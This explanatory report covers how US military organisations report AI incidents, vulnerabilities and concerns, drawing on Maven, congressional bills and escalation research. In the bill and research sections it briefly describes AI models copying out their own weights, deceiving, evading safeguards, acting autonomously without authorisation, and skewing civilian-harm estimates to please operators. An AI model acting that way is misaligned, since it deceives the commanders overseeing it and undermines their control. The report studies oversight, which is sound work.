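# How military organisations report AI risks and concerns up the chain of command

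## Military command and the AI systems it now uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort sensor data, suggest targets, draft paperwork and steer weapons. When one of these systems goes wrong, the person who notices is often fairly junior, such as an analyst reading a target list, a drone operator, a test engineer or an employee of the company that built the software. The people who can stop the system, repair it or warn its other users are several levels higher or in a different organisation. Military reporting of AI risks means getting information from those who notice a problem to those who can act on it. The United States is the best-documented case, and its arrangements are complicated.

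### Orders down, reports up

A chain of command is the line of commanders through which orders pass down and reports pass up. Each commander answers to one superior and is responsible for what the units below do. In an army, a company commander with perhaps 150 soldiers reports to a battalion commander, who reports to a brigade commander, and so on up to a general and finally to civilian leaders. By custom, a soldier takes a problem to the immediate superior first, and the superior decides whether it goes further. Most problems should stop there, because a general cannot read what ten thousand people write. Commanders at each level therefore settle what they can and send up a summary of the rest.

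Commanders of all but the smallest units have a staff of officers who look after personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics, plans and communications. These officers advise the commander and draft orders in the commander's name, but they do not command the units below. Much of what a commander learns comes through them. An analyst who distrusts a recommended target will normally tell the head of the intelligence section, who decides whether to tell the commander. AI software does not fall under any single section. The intelligence or operations section deals with its output, the communications section deals with the network it runs on, and the contract for it is usually handled outside the headquarters.

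American forces also answer to two lines of authority. The operational line, which directs missions, runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to a combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for a region or a function. The administrative line, which recruits, trains, equips and disciplines the forces, runs through the Army, Navy and Air Force departments. A Marine on a mission in the Gulf takes orders for it from Central Command, which covers the Middle East, while the Marine Corps handles the Marine's training, equipment and promotion. Britain and Australia similarly divide authority between a joint headquarters that runs operations and the services that supply the forces.

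The division between the administrative and operational lines of command is less clear for software. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Marine Corps message that opened accounts on the military's main AI platform to authorised personnel at every level from 1 October 2026. The message came down the administrative line, but some of the senior Marine headquarters get their accounts through the combatant command they support, which is on the operational line. Commands must also name an "implementation lead" and identify that person's counterparts at the levels above and below. A Marine who thought the software was wrong could reasonably report it to the intelligence section, the implementation lead or the combatant command that issued the account.

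### Who else holds information

Several bodies outside a unit know things about an AI system that the unit does not. The programme office buys the system. It writes the requirements, manages the contract and pays for changes, so it normally knows about defects that users have never heard of. Testers know how the system performed in trials and under which conditions. Military lawyers, called judge advocates in the American services, review weapons for legality and advise commanders on particular strikes. Inspectors general investigate complaints of wrongdoing, waste and reprisal, and may hold testimony that never went to a commander.

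The supplier often knows the most about the software, because it built it and may run it day to day. The platform in the Marine Corps message, for example, is "government-owned, contractor-operated". A unit can see what the system recommended on a given day, but it has to ask the company or the programme office whether the company changed something the week before.

None of these bodies has all the information about a system. The testers who have its trial results may never see it in combat, and the analysts who do may never read those results.

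### The Pentagon's AI office

One office is supposed to lead on AI for the whole department, but its place in the hierarchy has changed repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces its history to June 2018, when the Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its Chief Information Officer. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered a successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which reported directly to the deputy secretary. According to the trade news site DefenseScoop, the CDAO absorbed the old centre, the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's staff and two software programmes, Advana and Maven. It reached full operating capability in 2022.

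On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The CDAO (2025) presented this as a way to speed up AI across the department. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion", and Jack Shanahan, the first director of the 2018 centre, thought it would tell the force that AI was not a priority. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the move would add no review layers. That may be true of approvals, but a warning sent formally from the AI office to the deputy secretary now passes through one more official than in 2022. The debate over the move was mostly about how fast the Pentagon would field AI and how much influence the office would have, and hardly about how faults would be reported.

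The under secretary, Emil Michael, is also the department's chief technology officer. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* puts the CDAO in a group with five other technology bodies under him, among them the research agency DARPA. ("Department of War" is a secondary title that the Department of Defense has used since September 2025; only Congress can change the legal name.)

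In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". On 13 November the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (SIO), according to the official statement summarised in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Existing programmes continue under the new name. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term does not alter existing regulations on AI. The change does not mark a technical milestone either. Directives and statutes from before November 2026 use the office's old name.

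Cameron Stanley heads the SIO and Andy Mapes is his principal deputy, the only two posts listed on the office's public leadership page in late November. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who directs the Maven programme. An unnamed source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer did, and that several other senior jobs were empty. Users inside the department may still know whom to contact, since they have internal directories and classified networks. Congress and outside companies have more difficulty because they have to ask.

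### The systems in service

Three kinds of AI matter most for reporting, and they differ in what a failure looks like and who is present to see it.

**Decision-support systems** analyse data and recommend options, such as targets, to a human who decides. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to use machine learning to identify objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Maven now combines drone and satellite imagery with troop records, logistics data and other intelligence. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data.

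*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary. Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, took place between those dates. Stanley credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. In March, Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a formal programme of record, an established acquisition programme with its own budget line, by the end of the fiscal year. Palantir's contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

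*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example of how such a system enters a decision. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media posts, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move, and asks for options that use only aircraft already nearby. The new option involves a munition with a larger blast radius and includes a revised estimate of harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk of losing the target against the added risk to civilians. A human makes the decision, but almost all the options and information they consider came from the software.

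Rosen and Anderson-Samways note reports that Maven incorporates Claude, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic sued the administration in March 2026 in a dispute over its Pentagon contract.

**General chatbots** reach far more people. GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened to service members, civilian staff and contractors in December 2025, offers Google's Gemini and, since the end of August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok. Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, and that about 80,000 were using generative AI when the present administration took office. Harper (2026) reported those numbers on 23 September in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. A day later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in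 one week*. The figures conflict unless they count different things, which they may. Either way, most of the workforce has tried GenAI.mil.

Most of this is office work, where a mistake does less harm than it would in targeting. But users have also built their own agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The CDAO counted hundreds of thousands of them in the platform's first six months. Mazol also said the department would put frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, onto its secret and top-secret networks.

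**Autonomous weapons** can, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Patriot missile battery among weapons that have been able to do this under defined conditions for decades. The more recent growth is in cheap drones. Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, reported that American forces first used LUCAS, which they reverse-engineered from an Iranian design, in the February 2026 strikes on Iran. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) gives the number of unmanned and counter-drone systems that went to Central Command this year. That total combines drones with defences against them and doesn't show how many can choose their own targets. On 30 September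 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, described as a way to bring drone operations together.

These weapons pose their own reporting problem. ARI explains that they are appealing partly because they keep working when an enemy jams the link to their operators. But while the link is jammed, nobody is watching if a weapon makes an error, and a one-way drone destroys itself along with any unsent data.

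Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, although Maven has played a part in far more strikes than any newly fielded autonomous weapon is known to have.

### Why faults in AI are hard to report

Military fault reporting works tolerably well for faults like a cracked axle, where a mechanic can see at a glance what is broken and on which truck. AI faults differ in three ways.

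Many units use the same model. Mazol said the department was spreading Maven to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau, so a flaw in one of its recognition models could appear in the Middle East and the Pacific in the same week. Neither combatant commander has authority over the other, and their operational chains of command meet only at the secretary of defense. A report that stays in the chain of command would have to go that high to reach everyone affected, and few reports about software ever will. Local changes also make faults harder to trace. Stanley told the September conference that operational users rebuild the developers' process to suit themselves. He meant this as praise, and it probably does improve the tool, but a unit with a bad result then has to work out whether the fault lies in the shared model or in its own alterations.

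Many errors show up only as a pattern across a large number of cases. In a hypothetical example, a system mislabels 2 per cent of vehicles when it is working normally and 4 per cent after a faulty update. An analyst who checks 50 vehicles should expect one error before the update and two after it. But a healthy system will produce two or more errors in a batch of 50 about a quarter of the time, so two errors would not seem worth reporting. Across a hundred such analysts, the total would rise from about 100 errors in 5,000 checks to about 200, which is far more than chance would explain. To detect the fault, analysts have to log mistakes that look trivial individually, and someone has to combine their records.

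Some faults would not show up as individual mistakes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that has learned to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Every target on its list could be genuine, but the selection would still be skewed. They also worry about systems that bias their estimates of civilian harm towards what the operator wants to hear. Researchers have observed the underlying behaviours in experiments with frontier models, which makes them plausible in a military system but does not show that they have occurred in one.

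The arithmetic above also assumed that analysts recognise errors on sight, which they often cannot do. A decision-support system is useful because it finds things people miss, so a surprising output is sometimes a real find. Suppose the system marks a farm building as a command post. It may have linked three faint signals that people had missed, or it may have misread a kind of roof that was missing from its training data. The two cases can look identical on the screen, even down to the confidence score. ARI contrasts such systems with Aegis and Patriot, which follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace after an accident. A trained model has no such rules to trace. On unfamiliar terrain it can be wrong with high confidence, and ARI judges that operators cannot reliably catch these errors at the time.

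Time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own doubts, make this worse. Human analysts also misidentify buildings, and ARI itself credits Maven's image recognition with reducing analyst error, but a tool that reduces the total number of mistakes can still make the remaining ones harder to spot.

ARI writes that operations in the Iran campaign, which used Maven, produced documented targeting errors, and that it is unclear whether analysts have the capacity to assess what the AI recommends. A wrong strike in the campaign is not necessarily Maven's error, since the intelligence may have been stale or the analyst may have overruled a correct recommendation. To determine what went wrong, an investigator needs a record of what the system recommended, what data it used and what the humans then did. The analyst who was there may have seen only the recommendation.

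## What should be reported: incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and concerns

An analyst who doubts an AI system's recommendation has to decide whether to report the doubt and how to classify it. Reports about AI fall into four kinds: incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and concerns.

An **AI incident** is an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or seriously underperforms. A **near miss** is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An **AI vulnerability** is a weakness that someone could exploit or that could make the system fail, even if neither has happened yet. A **concern** is a person's reasoned worry about a system or its use when no event has yet occurred.

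Incidents and near misses happen at a particular time and place. A vulnerability is a property of the system and can exist for years before anything happens. A concern is a person's worry that something is wrong, and it may turn out that the problem is with the software, that it is with the people using it, or that there is no problem.

### An invented example

Suppose a target-recommendation tool searches drone and satellite images for mobile missile launchers, which are long vehicles with a tube or rail on the back. After an update from the supplier, the tool works as well as before in clear air, but in dusty conditions it now sometimes marks a civilian lorry as a launcher. Analysts check each recommendation against a second image and take the lorries off the list, so nobody fires at one.

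This one fault could lead to all four kinds of report. The tool's tendency to confuse the two vehicles in dust is a vulnerability from the moment the update goes live, even if the air stays clear for a month. A lorry that gets onto the target list and comes off again is a near miss. If an analyst overlooks the mistake and an aircraft hits the lorry, that is an incident. An analyst who has seen no errors but knows that nobody tested the update in dust has a concern. A strike on a lorry would probably start an investigation whatever the reporting rules were, but the other three are much easier to leave unreported.

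### The House definition

Congress has been trying to write such categories into law. The fullest attempt is section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee's draft from May 2026 for the annual defense bill. It would create a central Pentagon programme to collect and act on reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, called the programme the first of its kind and found many of its details vague.

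The committee approved the bill in June with the reporting programme among its technology provisions, according to MeriTalk, and the full House had passed it by 22 July. The programme was probably still in the bill at that point, because the official catalogue entry for the passed version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists section 2224b of title 10, the number the draft gave the programme. The Senate's version had cleared only its committee by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On 8 December the two chambers each released a new text, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) described differences still to settle, so Congress could still change or drop the May wording.

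Under the House draft, a "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does any one of these things:

- (A) "causes unintended operational, safety, or security harm";
- (B) "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails";
- (C) "materially degrades mission performance or reliability", either in real use or in a setting that represents it;
- (D) operates in a way that, in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, could have led to significant unintended harm of the kinds in (A).

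Part (A) sets no minimum level of harm, so a damaged drone counts as well as a wrong strike. The word "causes" is ambiguous for decision-support systems, because a human makes the final choice. A unit that wanted to avoid a report could argue that the analyst caused the harm and the tool only made a suggestion. The definition does not rule out this reading, although it would exclude most failures of systems like Maven, which is almost certainly not the intention. "Unintended" also excludes harm that a commander foresaw and accepted, such as civilian deaths already included in the estimate.

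Part (B) depends on the system's written approval. If the approval for the launcher-finding tool restricts it to clear air, using it in a dust storm is an incident even when every recommendation is correct, but if the approval does not mention dust, the same use is within limits. A programme with a vague approval will therefore, perversely, have fewer incidents under (B) than one with a careful approval.

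Part (C) covers poor performance that harms nobody, in realistic exercises as well as operations. It does not define how much degradation is material. Taking a few lorries off a list takes an analyst some minutes a day, which most people would not call material.

Part (D) covers near misses and fits the lorry example best. It requires only that the tool behaved in a way that could foreseeably have led to significant harm, so nobody has to prove that an aircraft was about to fire. Here it is easy to foresee a tired analyst, a missing second image, or a target that is about to move, leaving no time to look. Because the word "significant" appears in (D) but not in (A), a small harm is reportable if it occurred but not if it only might have. That seems sensible, since almost any software error might have caused some small harm.

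The draft separately defines a "covered AI vulnerability" as an "exploitable weakness, vulnerability, or systemic issue" in an AI system or a related component. To qualify, it must be able to materially affect the mission, compromise the system's integrity, create a safety risk or produce unauthorised or unintended behaviour. "Related component" presumably includes cameras and data feeds. It is unclear whether "exploitable" applies only to "weakness" or to all three terms. If it applies to all three, an ordinary bug that no enemy could use might not count.

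The lorry fault is a vulnerability on either reading, because an enemy who learned of it could send lorries through dust to fill the target list with false entries. The people using the tool could report each lorry as an incident under (D), or report the fault once as a vulnerability. The fault report is more useful to an engineer because it identifies what needs repair. But the analyst usually sees only the lorries, and may not know that there was an update or that dust is involved.

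### The Senate bill's list

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee. The bill also defines a "covered incident", but its definition overlaps little with the House one. The House draft describes what an AI system does, regardless of who notices, while the Senate bill lists events, mostly security-related, that suppliers of frontier models would have to report to the Pentagon.

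The list begins with theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), including attempts by the model itself to copy them out. It also covers attempts by foreign adversaries to get at sensitive information or systems, compromises of the supply chain, and tampering with training data, safety filters or updates. Item (E) is the discovery of a material vulnerability, which the House draft treats as a separate kind of report. The last item, (G), is anything else for which the secretary of defense decides timely notice is necessary. Theft of weights by a person would not obviously count as an incident under the House draft, because the AI system would have taken no action.

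Item (F) is the unusual one. It covers "any materially concerning model behavior" and gives examples:

- much greater ability in hacking, or abilities related to chemical or biological weapons;
- deceptive behaviour, or evasion of safeguards;
- autonomous action that nobody authorised;
- automated research in national security fields, or towards more powerful AI.

Several of these are abilities rather than faults. A supplier would have to tell the Pentagon if a model became much better at hacking, even if it had not malfunctioned or harmed anyone, and even if the customer wanted a hacking tool. Item (F) comes closest in either text to making a worry reportable, but the worry has to be about something the model does or can do.

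The duty does not fit the lorry case well. It falls only on companies that supply a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose or other large-scale model that the secretary has designated as significant for national security. The maker of a specialised vehicle recogniser may not be one. The behaviour must also pose a significant risk to national security or to the Department's "operations, personnel, or systems". Civilian lorry drivers are none of these, so a lawyer would have to argue indirectly that wrongful strikes damage operations, which they do. Item (F) applies only to behaviour that the supplier had not previously disclosed. A supplier that mentioned trouble with dust before delivery would have no duty under (F) to report that the trouble had become common.

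Another part of the Senate bill gives the analyst more guidance. It treats AI that recommends targets for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" application, and the people accountable for such an application must have "procedures for elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents". A lorry labelled as a launcher is clearly an anomalous output. The bill does not specify how many anomalous outputs should be reported or how far up the chain of command they should go.

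S. 4656 deliberately leaves some of this uncertainty for the secretary to resolve in guidance, which would be due within 90 days of enactment and would include examples of covered incidents and factors for judging whether one is material. Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a further bill in October, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, though neither bill has become law. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the October bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Its reporting categories include past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behaviours.

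### Hard cases

**An error that a human corrected.** Part (D) of the House definition covers the lorry error that the analyst corrected, and the draft calls for reporting of "any" covered incident. Read literally, that means a report for every corrected error. The objection is that a tool that over-recommends, with a human who removes the mistakes, may be working as designed, and a formal report for every correction would overwhelm the people who read them. But a correction shows only that the check worked on that occasion, and it has to work every time. The sensible practice is probably to log every corrected error and to report a type of error once, when it is new or becomes more frequent. The draft allows this but does not require it.

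**A system may work as designed but be used beyond its tested purpose.** Suppose testers evaluated the launcher tool as a way to choose where a drone should look next. A headquarters short of drones then begins to treat the tool's list as targets ready to strike. The tool is still right 95 per cent of the time, as it was in trials, but that accuracy is far too low for dropping bombs, even though it is very good for pointing a camera.

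Part (B) covers this case if the approval stated the purpose and if "operates outside" includes users taking the system beyond its limits. Part (D) would be a reasonable fallback. The vulnerability definition does not apply, because there is nothing wrong with the tool. The Senate list does not include misuse by authorised users. Its item (E) covers misuse only where a vulnerability or a failure of access controls could permit it.

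Other provisions in both bills would make such misuse easier to recognise, because an analyst has to know what a system was tested for to report that it is being used for something else. Section 1513 of the House draft would require the Pentagon to update its policies on AI that influences decisions to use force, including requirements for testing, operational use and rapid revalidation. S. 4656 would require a record of a high-consequence application's intended missions, environments and known limitations before anyone deploys it.

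Suppose the tool's accuracy falls slowly from 95 to 88 per cent over eight months, as the enemy repaints its launchers and the season changes. Part (C) of the definition describes this well, but the definition's opening words require "an event", and the decline did not happen on any one day. Each week's accuracy is about the same as the week before, so only a comparison with the original trials shows the drop. Someone could report it as a "systemic issue" under the vulnerability definition, but only after measuring it. The Senate bill would require continuous monitoring after deployment, which could produce that measurement, but its list of incidents does not include gradual decline.

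An officer may worry that analysts are over-relying on an AI system because they used to spend two minutes on each recommendation and now spend ten seconds. No wrong strike has followed, and the analysts may simply have become quicker. This is not an incident, because no event has occurred. It is not clearly a vulnerability either, because the draft places the weakness "in" an AI system or a related component, and an analyst is not naturally a component. The Senate phrase "elevating uncertainty" could stretch to cover the officer's worry, although it more naturally means uncertainty about a particular output.

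Both texts therefore leave out most concerns. A rule could permit people to report concerns without requiring them to. There is a fair argument against a requirement, since people worry about many things and nobody could report them all. The omission also means that an officer who reports over-reliance on AI could not be sure of protection against retaliation, because the House draft gives that protection for reports of covered incidents and vulnerabilities.

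### Escalation thresholds

An escalation threshold is the rule for when a matter must go to a higher level. It may be a number (five errors in a week), a level of harm (any death) or a type of event (any theft of model weights). The House draft sets a low threshold. All covered incidents and vulnerabilities would go promptly to one official, who would sort them by whether they need a local, programme-level or Department-wide response. This moves much of the judgement from the analyst to the official, but the analyst still has to decide whether a degradation is "material" or a possible harm "significant" before reporting it.

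Any reporting threshold involves a trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how large that trade-off can be. Suppose 40 units use the launcher tool and each checks 200 recommendations a week. Normally 1 per cent are wrong, or two a week per unit. One unit is in a dusty area, where the update has raised the rate to 3 per cent, or six a week. These are averages, and the weekly counts vary by chance. The first three rows use the total number of errors. The last row counts only lorries marked as launchers, assuming that this mistake makes up one in twenty of the normal errors and all of the extra ones.

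| A unit reports when it sees, in one week | Chance that the dusty unit reports that week | False alarms from the other 39 units |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors | 94% | about 13 a week |
| 5 or more errors | 72% | about 2 a week |
| 8 or more errors | 25% | about 2 a year |
| 2 or more lorries marked as launchers | 92% | about 9 a year |

With a threshold of eight errors, the dusty unit would take about four weeks on average to send its first report. With a threshold of three, it would probably report in the first week, but a dozen units with nothing wrong would too.

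The threshold for reporting should be low, because a missed warning can kill people and a single false alarm only wastes time. It should not be as low as possible, because enough false alarms will cause warnings to be missed. A report is worth making when p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that the fault is real, L is the loss that a timely report would prevent and C is the harm done by the time and attention spent looking into it. If L is a thousand times C, any chance above one in a thousand is enough. But C rises as false alarms accumulate, because the same few people read all the reports and will read later ones less carefully or with more delay.

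The rule in the last row of the table works better than raising or lowering the threshold. It detects the fault almost as often as the most sensitive rule, with a small fraction of the false alarms, because the tool rarely makes this particular mistake when it is working properly. But this rule can be used only if analysts in every unit record the kind of error they saw in the same words, and if someone knows how common each kind was before the update.

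### A test against real incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether written criteria pick out the AI incidents that deserve attention. They studied civilian regulation as it stood in April 2026 and used "escalate" to mean that an incident needs international coordination. A military headquarters would face much the same problem in designing its own criteria.

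Eight criteria, narrowed from 27, form a flowchart for assessing AI incidents. The original 27 came from AI rules, incident databases and older reporting systems in fields such as health, finance and aviation. Assessors first check whether AI was a causal factor and whether the incident is in scope. They then escalate a few kinds of event at once, without proof of harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. For everything else, they consider any related incidents with a shared cause, the type and severity of harm, any spread across borders, any irreversible harm across borders, and whether the incident was a near miss. They then mark each incident "escalate", "alert" (worth sharing information about) or "discard".

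The researchers then ran ten documented incidents through the flowchart, noting the step at which each would have triggered and on what evidence. They also varied the facts to see when the result changed. Five incidents were escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. The criteria worked well for a single severe event with a clear AI role, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude. They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small cases. For instance, users of the chatbot Grok were at one point making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. No single image would have passed the severity test, and the incident was escalated only because the framework let assessors group the images.

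The only case about military targeting, the Israeli army's reported use of the systems Lavender and The Gospel to identify targets, was discarded at the scope step. Gomez and colleagues proposed no exclusions of their own, but their framework defers to existing regulations, which often exclude military uses. The result is not evidence of whether the systems worked, but it means a defence ministry could not adopt civilian criteria unchanged, because its own cases would be excluded before anyone assessed the harm.

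The study also discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Requiring such confirmation would be a problem in military rules, because investigators may not know in the first days after a wrong strike whether the software was at fault. If a report has to wait until someone shows that AI caused the harm, the logs may already be gone. It would be safer to accept reports in which AI may have contributed, with a note of how confident the reporter is. The study's causation step already allows for degrees of confidence.

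This small study offers modest evidence. Ten incidents cannot represent every type of risk, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the steps differently. They also tested a framework they had designed themselves, with no independent answer key. The results depended a good deal on judgement. The Grok case and a case about psychological harm to chatbot users were both escalated on their combined severity, although neither reached the required level in any single category of the written scale. The study is more useful for its explanation of why criteria miss things, which rests on the wording of actual laws as well as on the ten cases.

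Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in current rules, some of which the House draft avoids. One is that many rules require a report only after harm is confirmed. Under California's SB 53, for example, theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The House draft does not have this problem because of part (D) and its definition of a vulnerability. The World Health Organization goes further for a few diseases, such as smallpox, and requires notification of even a single case. A military equivalent might be to require units to report any AI recommendation to strike a hospital, even if the analyst rejected it immediately.

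Reporting rules also tend to treat incidents separately, but the EU's digital resilience rules require banks to add up related incidents that have the same root cause. The official in the House draft would look for trends across reports, although they could only use what is reported to the office.

A third weakness is wording too vague to test, such as "materially" and "significant", which the House draft does not define. A numerical threshold can be as bad if it is too high. SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, leave out many incidents. The EU's banking rules set several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption. An armed force could set similar thresholds for each system, such as an error rate or a number of wrong recommendations of one type.

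Finally, the rules are written for separate events, while some harms are continuous. Gomez and colleagues call these standing conditions. The slow decline in accuracy is also continuous, as over-reliance would be if it is real. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud every month and escalate when losses go outside a tolerance set beforehand. Organisations would agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously and then choose the limits. For the launcher tool, this would mean establishing the normal range for how often it mistakes lorries for launchers and raising an alarm when the rate leaves that range. It would work only if analysts recorded every lorry they took off the list, including in weeks when nothing seemed wrong.

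## Reporting through commanders

Most reports in an armed force start on the command route, where a person tells their immediate superior, who tells the next one up. Suppose an analyst at a brigade headquarters in the Gulf uses the launcher-finding tool from the earlier example. Over two dusty days, the tool has misidentified four lorries as launchers. The analyst has taken them off the target list and suspects that the latest update caused the errors.

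The analyst reports the suspicion to the head of the intelligence section, who, if it seems plausible, mentions it to the brigade commander, perhaps as one of thirty items in an evening briefing. The brigade commander can raise it with the division commander, who can raise it with the general commanding land forces in the region. After that it would go to the combatant commander and finally to the secretary of defense. Anyone along the way can settle the matter, ask for more evidence or send it on, and how far it needs to go depends on what has to change.

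| Who acts | What that person can do | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Take a lorry off the list | The tool goes on marking lorries as launchers |
| Head of the intelligence section | Have two analysts check every launcher found in dust | Other headquarters use the tool as before |
| Brigade commander | Forbid the tool in dust throughout the brigade | Other brigades use it as before |
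| Combatant commander | Forbid it in dust throughout the region | Other regions use it as before |
| Secretary of defense | Restrict it throughout the armed forces | The fault is still in the software |

Nobody in the table can repair the tool. The programme office can go back to the previous version or pay the supplier to retrain the model, but it is outside the brigade's chain of command. At some level the report has to leave that chain, and whoever sends it out has to know where it should go.

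*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals through which authority, direction, and control is exercised". This definition covers orders passed down the chain but not reports sent up it. However, the memorandum ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, within 90 days.

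### What existing rules require

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, mainly covers approval. Under the 2023 version, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before any unit receives it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Weapons that attack only targets a human has selected are generally exempt, as are human-supervised defences of bases and ships against sudden attack.

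A new version of an approved weapon needs its own review if its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the original's. Most of these changes happen in the field or at the supplier, far from the three officials. If a unit starts using a drone in a crowded port when it was reviewed for the open sea, someone has to notice and report the change up the chain. The directive provides for monitoring and further testing, but does not give the drone's operator a reporting channel or a deadline.

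The weapon in use can also come to differ from the approved one without any decision by the unit, because an update or learning in the field can change how an AI system behaves after lawyers have reviewed it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) list this among the risks for a defence organisation in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal for attaching legal controls to AI systems. They argue that the duty to review a new weapon should apply again after such a change.

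NSPM-11 required the secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. In November, Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence of whether the update had happened, so the 2023 text is the latest version available to outsiders. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that the directive's definitions should be updated because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

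Directive 2311.01, on the Pentagon's law-of-war programme, contains a much clearer duty to report. The 2020 version requires service members, civilian employees and contractors who accompany the force to report any incident that may involve a violation of the law of war, whoever committed it. They usually report through the chain of command, but may go to an inspector general or a military lawyer instead. A commander who receives credible information about such an incident must report it promptly, both up the operational chain and to the military department concerned. A violation need not be established first, as long as a reasonable commander would think the information deserves further review.

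That standard would suit AI faults well because it sets a low threshold for reporting, applies to everyone, including contractors, and sends reports up two lines at once. But it covers only conduct that may have broken the law, so a software fault alone would not trigger a report.

**Commanders' own lists** cover what the directives leave out. They list the facts a commander needs for a decision and wants to hear immediately, at any hour. American doctrine calls these commander's critical information requirements. Some concern the enemy, such as the movement of a reserve force, and others concern friendly troops, such as the loss of an aircraft. The staff proposes items and the commander approves them. A good list is short, because staff officers can watch for only a limited number of things, and it changes with the operation.

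A headquarters that depends on Maven might well list an outage of the system, because everyone notices an outage and its effect on operations is obvious. It is less likely to list a rise in the error rate from 1 to 3 per cent, since few commanders would know what decision to make in response.

### Faults outside all of these rules

The reporting requirements described so far do not cover the four lorries. The tool recommends targets and does not attack them, so it is not a weapon under Directive 3000.09. No aircraft fired, so there is no possible violation to report under Directive 2311.01. Misidentified lorries are not on the commander's list either, unless the commander thought to include them beforehand. The analyst may still report them, and a conscientious one probably will, but no rule requires it.

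A strike on the wrong target is more likely to produce a report, though not necessarily one about the software. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. If the analyst and the commander made reasonable checks and were honestly mistaken, there is normally no violation, so the commander could decide in good faith that the incident does not meet the reporting standard in Directive 2311.01. If the commander does report it, the inquiry will naturally focus on whether people behaved properly, and it can clear everyone involved while the faulty model stays in use.

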